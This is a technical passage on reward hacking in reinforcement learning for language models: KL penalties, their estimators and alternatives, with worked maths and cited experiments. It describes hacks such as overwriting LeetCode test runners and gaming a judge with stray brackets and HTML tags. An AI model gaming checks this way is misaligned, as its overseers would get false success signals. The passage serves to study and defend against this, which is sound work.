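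False positives do more damage. A hack that always passes earns the full reward of 1 if the model states 100 percent confidence, so training would teach the model to state full confidence in it. The calibration term can also make hacking more attractive relative to an honest attempt. If an honest attempt has a 35 percent chance of success, it earns 0.35 on average under a plain correctness reward, about a third of what the hack earns. Under RLCR, it earns an average of 0.35², or about 0.12, which is about an eighth. Developers should therefore repair the verifier before adding a confidence reward.

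A calibration test that uses the training verifier will not reveal this, because a model that is certain of its hacks will look perfectly calibrated. The test needs labels from a stronger checker. Overall averages can also mislead. In the earlier audit example, the verifier accepted 4,000 of 10,000 responses and 4,060 were right, so the average confidence would have been almost correct even though 540 verdicts were wrong.

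Even with perfect labels, a calibrated confidence may not match the model's own uncertainty. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, estimate that uncertainty from how consistently a model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. A model might answer each question of a certain type the same way every time, yet get only 70 percent of those questions right. Stating 70 percent confidence would be well calibrated, but by their measure it would understate the model's confidence. They reward agreement with this measure separately, alongside rewards for accuracy and calibration. Calibration is more useful than this agreement for deciding whether to trust an answer.

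## What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

A KL penalty lowers the training objective by β for each unit of divergence from the reference policy. Its protection against reward hacking depends mostly on how often the reference policy already hacks and on whether a hack scores higher than a correct answer, though developers often treat the penalty as general protection.

### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

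For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over all responses y. Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by e^(r(y)/β) and divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

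The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence from π* is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimal policy for this objective.

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 30 percent of the time, hacks 5 percent of the time and fails 65 percent of the time. Correct answers and hacks both pass, so with a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.5, the optimal KL-regularised policy weights them by e² = 7.39 and failures by 1. The weights are then 221.7, 36.9 and 65. Dividing by their total gives a policy that answers correctly 68.5 percent of the time, hacks 11.4 percent of the time and fails 20.1 percent of the time.

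| β | Correct | Hack | Failure | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 50.9% | 8.5% | 40.6% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| 0.2 | 84.6% | 14.1% | 1.2% | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

The share of accepted responses that are hacks is the same at every β, because hacks and correct answers earn the same reward and so have their probabilities scaled by the same factor. β only determines how far the policy moves towards accepted responses as a whole. The hack rate among all responses still nearly triples, from 5 to 14.3 percent, as failures disappear. If the reference policy never solves a problem honestly but occasionally hacks it, all accepted responses to that problem are hacks, whatever the value of β.

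The result applies to each prompt separately. The hacked share across all prompts can still rise as pass rates change, and Li, Pandey and Chen calculate that this effect alone could add 5.7 percentage points to that share in their multiplication task.

### When a hack scores higher than a correct answer

A learned reward model can give a hack a higher score than a correct answer. Suppose a hack scores 2, a correct answer 1 and a failure 0, with the same reference policy as before. The ratio of hacks to correct answers at the optimum is (5/30)e^(1/β), so hacks outnumber correct answers when β is below 1/ln 6, or about 0.56.

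| β | Correct | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 20.1% | 35.4% |
| 0.78 | 45.4% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 39.6% | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| 0.2 | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0.1% |

Here β does affect which high-scoring responses the policy tends to produce. As β falls to about 0.78, correct answers become more common. Below that, hacks displace them.

Extra reward terms can have the same effect with a pass-or-fail verifier. If hacks are short enough to earn a brevity bonus of 0.5 and correct answers aren't, the ratio of hacks to correct answers rises by a factor of e^(0.5/β), which is about 150 when β is 0.1.

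### Overoptimisation curves

The same rise and fall appears in real training with learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on that model's preferences, optimised policies against these proxies, and tracked the larger model's score as the true reward.

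"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) fitted the gain in true reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gain was d(a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain was d(a − b ln d). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of divergence (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

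Gao and colleagues found that, in their reinforcement learning runs, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the true score. Like stopping the run early, the penalty could keep a policy from going past the peak in true score, but it did not raise that peak. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

Later work found similar curves for direct alignment algorithms, which train on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these algorithms' win rates as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain.

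Gao and colleagues found that more preference data reduced overoptimisation, but they had no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If training uses M comparisons, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may move at most K nats from the reference, then the gain in true reward is at most

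σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With pM = 1,000, the limit on the gain is 3.9σ, and a budget above about 7.6 nats cannot raise it. A thousand times as much data extends the useful budget to 14.5 nats but raises the limit only to 5.4σ.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted dependence on data explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. But the formula covers only errors that come from too few comparisons. If a test suite omits a case, running it on more responses will not make it check that case.

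### What it costs to adopt a hack

The LeetCode runs, in which hacking rose from 0.09 to about 79 percent of responses, show how little a small β deters a policy. Any policy with the higher hack rate must differ from the original by at least

0.79 ln(0.79/0.0009) + 0.21 ln(0.21/0.9991) = 5.0 nats

This is the minimum because it assumes that the policy changes only how often it hacks. At β = 0.001, the KL penalty for the shift is 0.005 points. A hack scores 3 points more than a failure, so the gain can be as large as 0.79 × 3, or about 2.4 points. β would have to be about 0.47 for the penalty to cancel that gain.

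When β is small, the KL-regularised objective is only slightly higher at its optimum than for a policy that always hacks. On a problem that the reference policy solves 20 percent of the time and hacks 0.09 percent of the time, hacks would make up less than half a percent of accepted responses at the optimum, because the hacked share is invariant. Always answering correctly gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.2) = 1.6 nats from the reference policy, and always hacking gives ln(1/0.0009) = 7.0. At β = 0.001, the penalties differ by about 0.005 points, on a reward of 3.5. If training happens to reinforce the hack first, the penalty provides almost no incentive to switch back.

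Trainers often report the KL divergence as an average per token, whereas the 5.0 nats in this calculation are a total for the whole response. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.01 nats per token, which would be easy to miss on a chart. The GRPO objective divides both the reward term and the penalty by response length, so the trade-off between them stays the same when responses have similar lengths. But if an implementation subtracts β times the per-token average from the full reward, the penalty for the same shift is 500 times smaller.

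GRPO also divides the reward by its standard deviation, which rescales the reward but not the penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, a pass rate of p and a large group, this is equivalent to multiplying β by √(p(1 − p)). The effective β is half the nominal one at a pass rate of 50 percent and about a tenth of it at 1 percent. The penalty is therefore weak on hard problems, where GRPO also reinforces a lone hack most strongly.

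Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the optimum of each GRPO update with this division. Repeating the update brings the acceptance rate to a fixed point that is always above the reference policy's. All accepted responses to a prompt still have the same advantage, so the hacked share of accepted responses would not change at these optima, but the hack rate would rise with the acceptance rate.

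### Why training departs from the optimum

Real training takes small gradient steps, which don't preserve the hacked share even on a single prompt. Consider a prompt with one correct response and one hack, both accepted, whose probabilities π₁ and π₂ the model can adjust freely. Li, Pandey and Chen show that, without a KL penalty, the logarithm of their ratio changes at a rate of

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

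where V is the pass rate. Whichever response is already more common pulls further ahead until nearly every response passes. Starting from 30 percent correct and 5 percent hacks, this effect favours the correct answer. If the policy hacks more often than it answers correctly, it favours the hack.

Sharing weights between prompts also changes the hacked share, and a KL penalty counteracts these changes whether they are good or bad. In the multiplication task with a different wrong string for each prompt, training without a penalty removed most hacks and reached an accuracy of 0.978. With β = 0.3, the hacked share stayed at its initial 13 percent or so, and accuracy was 0.821. A hacked share of 13 percent caps accuracy at about 0.87, so rejected answers must account for the remaining five percentage points of error.

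In that experiment, the penalty prevented training from removing hacks. It should help when training would otherwise increase the hacked share, but this experiment is a poor test of that because the researchers varied β only at a learning rate where even a string accepted on every prompt had barely spread on average.

The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a small β can then make a policy collapse onto a few accepted answers. Suppose the network can represent a varied policy that passes 95 percent of the time and is 1 nat from the reference, or a repetitive one that always passes but is 6 nats away. The varied policy has the higher objective at β = 0.1 (0.85 against 0.40), but the repetitive one does at β = 0.001 (0.994 against 0.949). This prediction is qualitative, but a trick that works on every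 prompt would presumably be easy for such a policy to repeat.

### What the penalty can guarantee

Moya and colleagues consider training that starts at the reference policy, with an acceptance rate of p₀, and smoothly increases the penalised objective. The divergence K can then never exceed (1 − p₀)/β, because acceptance cannot rise above 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the hack rate can change by at most √(K/2).

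This guarantee requires a very large β. If the initial policy gives 30 percent correct answers and 5 percent hacks, limiting the change in the hack rate to 10 percentage points requires a K of at most 0.02, and so a β of at least 0.65/0.02 = 32.5. At that value, the optimal policy gives 30.6 percent correct answers, so training achieves almost nothing. The inequality is loose when hacks are rare, however. A divergence of 0.02 nats could double a hack rate of 5 percent, but could raise a rate of 0.09 percent only to about 1.2 percent.

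The bound also doesn't determine whether hacks become more or less common. Two tasks could have the same prompts, verifier and starting policy, but different correct answers. Say the verifier accepts responses of types A and B in both tasks, but only A is correct in the first and only B in the second. The rewards and KL penalties are identical, so training changes the policy in the same way in both. If A becomes rarer, there are fewer hacks in the second task but fewer correct answers in the first.

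Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method relying only on the policy and the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct answers. A KL penalty may still work on a particular task, because the proof only rules out a guarantee that holds for every task that fits the same verdicts. Labels from an audit can provide the information that the policy and verdicts lack.

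A KL penalty still gives a weaker guarantee when the verifier is so bad that wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* models training with such a verifier and finds that correct answers disappear completely without the penalty. Any KL coefficient β above zero prevents this total collapse, but the policy can settle arbitrarily close to it as β shrinks.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

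If the reward is unbounded, a policy may gain a lot of undeserved reward with very little KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows.

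Suppose that, under the reference policy, the probability of a reward error above x is x⁻³ for large x. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.02 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, the gain is still about 10 or more, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Policies of this kind can gain arbitrarily large reward while their divergence approaches zero. A policy so close to the reference has almost the same average true value, provided true value is not heavy-tailed.

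Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Catastrophic Goodhart cannot happen when the proxy reward has light tails. For example, if the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true value at the optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and that the true value has no upper limit. The independence assumption is doubtful. In one of their counterexamples, errors average zero and have light tails, but only mediocre responses have any error. Selecting for very high proxy rewards then picks mediocre responses with unusually large errors. They think a dependence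 between error and true value explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models. The scores of sampled text looked roughly normal in most tests, although one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The evidence also includes a search for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence found in 1 percent of its responses would be 13.35 nats from the reference but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A stronger search might find worse cases.

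Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur with pass-or-fail rewards, because they are bounded. It is a greater concern for rewards with no upper limit, such as trading profits. Clipping such a reward removes the heavy tail, but it would also remove a trading agent's incentive to avoid enormous losses. The theorem proves that bad policies exist near the reference, but not that training will find them. GRPO can reinforce only the responses it samples, and it would almost never sample a one-in-a-trillion response.

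### Chi-squared divergence

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues argue for replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare responses much more heavily:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

If training raises a hack from 0.09 to 79 percent of responses, the trained policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is at least 5.0 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is at least 690.

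Their main assumption is that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r on responses from the reference policy. The new policy also may not use any response that the reference policy never gives. They then prove that

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

where the gains are relative to the reference policy and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under it. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy must have improved on the true reward. The theorem also gives a coefficient for the penalty. The trainer should maximise the proxy reward minus σ_proxy √(1 − r²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

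In the example where a hack scores 2 and a correct answer scores 1, r is 0.67 and the coefficient is 0.43. The best policy under the chi-squared penalty then gives 70 percent correct answers and 30 percent hacks. With the KL penalty, no value of β gives more than 45 percent correct answers. The KL optimum multiplies the ratio of hacks to correct answers by an exponential of the difference in reward, whereas under chi-squared a response's multiplier grows only linearly with its reward.

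Chi-squared has no such advantage when hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, because its optimum also multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. The hacked share for each prompt therefore stays the same. Developers need an estimate of r to calculate the coefficient, and they can get one only by labelling a sample of responses with the true reward. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the right-hand side is positive, which may never happen.

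For language models, the measured advantage of the chi-squared penalty over KL was small. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a learned reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The gap of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation across seeds, which was 0.27. The choice of divergence therefore mattered far less than having a penalty.

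For agents that take many steps, what the penalty compares may matter more than which divergence it uses. In a simulation of insulin dosing, training with a KL penalty on individual actions did not improve on the reference policy, because small reductions in dose together led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising differences in how often the trained and reference policies reached each combination of state and action worked much better, with either KL or chi-squared divergence. When a language model gives a single response, the two approaches are equivalent.

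### Where a KL penalty helps most

The best argument for a KL penalty is that many reward errors involve behaviour very unlike the reference policy's, such as gibberish that a learned reward model scores highly. Hand-written rewards can have the same weakness. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the policy raised average speed by making cars wait indefinitely on motorway ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

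A KL penalty is very effective against responses that the reference policy is very unlikely to give. If the reference policy gives a kind of response with probability q, the penalty for always giving it is β ln(1/q). The gibberish that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340, so even at β = 0.001 the penalty for always producing it would be 1.34 points, more than the whole reward for a correct answer under a pass-or-fail verifier. At the same β, the penalty for always overwriting the LeetCode tests is only 0.007 points, because the reference policy is far more likely to do that.

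Verifier hacks often resemble the LeetCode example more than gibberish. A program that passes weak tests or a guessed final answer can look much like an ordinary response, and the reference policy may already produce it fairly often. The KL penalty also protects less if earlier fine-tuning taught the reference policy to hack. If the reference policy's hack rate rises from 0.09 to 5 percent, always hacking requires a KL divergence of 3.0 nats instead of 7.0.

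## Setting the KL term in practice, and the alternatives

A KL penalty does little against hacks that the reference policy already produces, so developers who train against rule-based verifiers often leave it out or keep it only for stability. Those who keep it have to choose a reference policy, a coefficient β and an estimator of the divergence, and decide whether to put the penalty in the reward or the loss.

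### Whether to use the term

*DeepSeekMath* kept the KL penalty in 2024, but many later recipes dropped it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) cites DAPO, a 2025 recipe for reasoning models that omitted the penalty to save memory and let the policy explore further from its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers dropped it when training with rule-based rewards, and Kimi among those whose developers kept it for stability.

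Recent reports are just as divided. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed the term for a science and maths model because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. *DeepTool* (2026) lists a β of 0 for a model that uses tools. *ReviewGuard* (2026) uses 0.1 for a peer-review model, to prevent overoptimisation.

DeepSeek now varies the KL penalty by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in maths. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models trained with GRPO at settings close to the company's earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better data and environments, so the developers probably don't expect much from further tuning of the KL term.

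The main argument for keeping a KL penalty when the verifier is reliable is that training can become unstable without one. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained small transformers from scratch to reverse a sequence of tokens, and rewarded only fully correct outputs. On seven-token sequences, GRPO's error rate was 14.5 percent with the penalty and 66.6 percent without it. On eight-token sequences, the rates were 27.6 and 92.5 percent. However, the reference in these runs was the snapshot of the policy that had generated the current batch. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved on each batch, much as GRPO's clip does, but did not keep the policy close to its initial state.

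Shah and colleagues did use the starting model as the reference. They tested asynchronous training, in which responses come from a copy of the policy that is several updates out of date. Runs without a penalty became unstable, but a β of only 0.005 kept training stable if the penalty was implemented suitably. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) likewise needed a small β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. But when Shah and colleagues used fresh responses to train a model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, it did best with no penalty.

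### Which reference policy

If the reference stays fixed at the starting checkpoint, the KL penalty grows as the policy improves and moves away from that checkpoint, which can eventually stop useful learning. One solution is a reference reset, which periodically replaces the reference with the current policy.

In theory, resets gradually remove the penalty's protection. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies every response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), so i rounds at β produce the same policy as one round at β/i. In the earlier example where a hack scores twice as much as a correct answer, the policy would hack 20 percent of the time after one round at β = 1 and 96 percent of the time after five.

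Resets nevertheless worked well when Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised the policies against a learned reward model and used a stronger reward model to measure how often the resulting summaries beat the reference summaries.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
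| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets, so a weaker penalty cannot be the whole explanation. The size of the gradient jumped after each reset and fell again only once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. The researchers therefore recommend continuing each round after the reward stops rising.

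Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually instead. Their anchor is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights:

θ_anchor ← ηθ_anchor + (1 − η)θ

The best results came with η = 0.99 and an anchor update every ten steps, which makes the anchor lag the policy by roughly 1,000 steps. For a three-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, the moving anchor raised average accuracy from 31.2 to 34.8 percent.

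Neither approach is safe if the policy has already started to hack, because the new reference will hack too. A policy that always hacks must diverge by at least 7.0 nats from the original LeetCode model, but by only 0.69 (ln 2) from a reference that hacks half the time. Developers should therefore audit the policy before each reset, or regularly if the reference moves continuously.

*DeepSeek-V4* also uses a KL divergence to merge its specialists into a single student model, in a stage called on-policy distillation. The student writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. The objective is a weighted sum of the student's divergences from more than ten specialists, with no separate reward. The student would presumably copy a specialist's hacks along with its skills, so the specialists need auditing before the merge.

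### Which β

Published values of β are hard to compare because trainers divide the reward and the penalty by different quantities. *DeepSeekMath*'s 0.04 and *ReviewGuard*'s 0.1, for example, may differ in effect by much more than a factor of 2.5. Developers who copy a β also need to copy the normalisation.

With a reliable verifier, smaller values of the KL coefficient β tend to work better. Shah and colleagues trained seven- and eight-billion-parameter models on competition maths with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and accuracy generally fell as β rose. With a learned reward model, too small a β risks overoptimisation.

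It may be easier to choose a divergence than a coefficient. In their 2019 work on human preferences, Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence and let the trainer adjust β after each batch:

β ← β(1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the KL target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9, the penalty coefficient β rises by 2 percent per batch until the divergence comes down. To find a target, developers can run a short trial with a weak penalty, audit several checkpoints, and use the divergence of the one with the highest audited quality.

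### Reward or loss, and which estimator

A trainer can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as early work with human preferences did, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. The two placements can have very different effects, even with the same estimator.

There are three common estimators. With u again standing for a token's reference probability divided by its current one, they are

k1 = −ln u
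k2 = (ln u)²/2
k3 = u − 1 − ln u

GRPO uses the k3 estimator. In the earlier example of a prompt with two one-token responses, the reference policy hacks 10 percent of the time and the current policy 50 percent, so the true divergence is 0.51. The last two columns show each estimator's average downward push on the log-odds of hacking, per unit of β. The correct push is 0.55, the derivative of the true divergence.

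| Estimator | Honest attempt | Hack | Average | Push when in the loss | Push when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

An accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still give an inaccurate gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the problem to automatic differentiation. When the estimate is in the loss, the software differentiates it for the responses already sampled but omits the effect of changing the weights on which responses the policy will sample.

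For k1, the remaining part of the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise. For k3, it is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which still pulls the policy towards the reference but has a different optimum. For k2, it is the correct gradient, even though k2 overestimates the divergence in this example.

When the KL estimate is subtracted from the reward, training reinforces responses with lower estimates. This works for k1, but k3 can reverse the penalty's effect. Suppose the reference model hacks 10 percent of the time and the policy now hacks 95 percent of the time. A hack then has a k3 of 1.4. An honest attempt has a k3 of 14.1 because the policy produces it much less often than the reference does, so the penalty would reinforce hacking.

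Shah and colleagues compared both estimators in both places, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths.

| Implementation | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best accuracy of the four |
| k3 in the loss | That of the opposite divergence | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

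With k1 in the reward rather than k3 in the loss, and β at 0.05 in both cases, Qwen's accuracy was 6 percent higher on maths and 19 percent higher on unfamiliar science questions, in relative terms. For Llama, the gains were 16 and 4 percent. But the same β may not give an equally strong KL penalty in the reward and in the loss, which could explain some of the difference.

Anyone who puts the penalty in the reward should also stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Shah and colleagues did. Otherwise, changing β can have no effect on the advantages. For example, if all eight responses to a prompt pass, and k1 adds up to 1 nat for four of them and 3 nats for the others, the advantages are +0.935 and −0.935 respectively, whether β is 0.1 or 0.0001.

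GRPO's usual choice, k3 in the loss, has another weakness. Its gradient gives each token a weight of 1 − u, which can be very large in magnitude when the policy gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the reference. In the case with 95 percent hacks, u is 18 for the honest attempt, so its weight is −17. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction that multiplies k3 by the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. For responses sampled from the current policy, the weight becomes −ln u, or −2.9 in this case, and the average gradient is correct for each token.

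Two other papers also use the gradient of k2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an estimator that combines it with the value of k3. For diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports using k2 because the exponential in k3 became unstable when applied to whole responses.

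Even a correct gradient for each token omits the effect of early tokens on later ones. For example, a comment such as "first, define the test runner" may be ordinary text but make a test override much more likely. A token-level penalty on the comment counts only the comment's own divergence, while a sequence-level penalty, such as k1 in the reward, also counts the divergence of everything that follows.

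Researchers disagree about whether a sequence-level or token-level KL penalty is better. Shah and colleagues favour the sequence-level penalty, while Zhang and Ba argue that it is unsuitable for long reasoning with reliable rewards, because it penalises each token for the divergence of all later tokens. In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, a moving anchor with a token-level penalty gave 34.8 percent accuracy, compared with 10.6 percent for WARP, an existing method that combines a moving anchor with a sequence-level penalty. Response length may explain part of the disagreement, because the sequence-level estimate gets noisier as responses get longer, and Shah and colleagues' main experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens.

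Zhang and Ba got a larger gain with a top-k estimator, which calculates the divergence exactly for the 32 most likely tokens at each position and uses sampling only for the rest. It raised accuracy from 34.8 to 42.3 percent when applied to the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one that doesn't depend on distance from a reference. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to a response greatly changes its score. A judge that gives full marks to a wrong answer only when it contains a particular arrangement of brackets would have such a peak. If the true reward changes more smoothly, the proxy must be wrong near a sharp peak. The training objective therefore becomes

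J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty on the gradient's squared length. To see why this favours flat peaks, suppose the reward falls by 50x² at a distance x from a sharp peak and by 0.5x² from a flat one. At a distance of 0.1, the squared slopes are 100 and 0.01. Random variation in training keeps the policy slightly away from any exact peak, so it pays a much larger penalty near the sharp one.

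The trainer approximates this penalty with a second gradient calculation. It computes the gradient of the loss, g₁, moves the weights a small distance ε along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses to get g₂. The update then follows g₁ + (γ/2)(g₂ − g₁)/ε. In one maths experiment, the second calculation lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time barely rose.

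The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with either a rule-based reward or a judge. The judge was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on the test set.

| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
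| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points, perhaps because it kept the policy close to a model that almost never succeeded. With the judge, training the larger model without regularisation nearly destroyed its accuracy, as the policy learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty and gradient regularisation both prevented this collapse, but the model was 12 points more accurate with gradient regularisation. The results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model are averages over three seeds.

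The rule-based reward combined correctness with a format bonus. Without regularisation, the smaller model optimised for the bonus to the detriment of accuracy. Gradient regularisation made it follow the format slightly less well but solve more problems. Giving the bonus only for correct answers would address the same problem more directly.

On the harder MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6 percent with gradient regularisation and 54.8 percent without. On the kinds of problem the original model solved less than 20 percent of the time, accuracy fell from 15.2 percent at step 250 to 14.3 percent at step 1,000 without regularisation, but rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent with it. Ackermann and colleagues describe the neglect of hard problems as a form of reward hacking, although it doesn't involve the verifier accepting wrong answers.

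Gradient regularisation also did best with learned reward models. On general instructions, a three-billion-parameter model's responses beat the reference responses 59.2 percent of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither. GPT-4.1-Nano both provided the training preferences and judged the results, so some of the gain could reflect its biases. In a comparison of three reward models, gradient regularisation helped most when the reward model was weak, but reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation with the most accurate one.

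The theory behind the method is less secure than the results. It assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, and a true reward that changes smoothly between similar responses. But text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a maths answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that gradient regularisation could favour a flat but incorrect peak, so a small gradient may be misleading.

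They saw no such case, but overwriting run_tests() in the LeetCode environment might be one. The trick can be written in many ways, so small changes to the policy would hardly reduce its reward. Gradient regularisation has not been tested there. The evidence for it is strongest for judges and reward models with narrow weaknesses, and comes only from models of up to three billion parameters.

### Early stopping, low-rank updates and supervised data

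Early stopping limits drift without a reference model. In the GSM8K runs with a judge, the true accuracy of the unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter model peaked early while the judge's scores kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have produced a better model, but finding the peak requires labels from a more reliable check than the one used for training.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The trainer can switch the corrections off to recover the reference model, so it doesn't need to store a second copy. This solves the memory problem that led *Aryabhata 2*'s developers to drop the KL term. But LoRA is unlikely to prevent simple hacks, because a behaviour such as always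 adding the same function probably needs only a small change to the weights.

Developers can also mix supervised examples into the reinforcement learning updates. OpenAI did this with pretraining text for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, to preserve abilities that training on human preferences had weakened. The examples protect whatever they cover, but if none of them resembles the prompts where hacking raises the reward, the policy can keep its general abilities and still learn the hack.

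### Choosing by type of reward

These are starting points, and they assume that developers have already audited the verifier.

| Reward | Starting point | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher or unit tests, fresh responses | β = 0 | A penalty often costs accuracy and barely deters common hacks |
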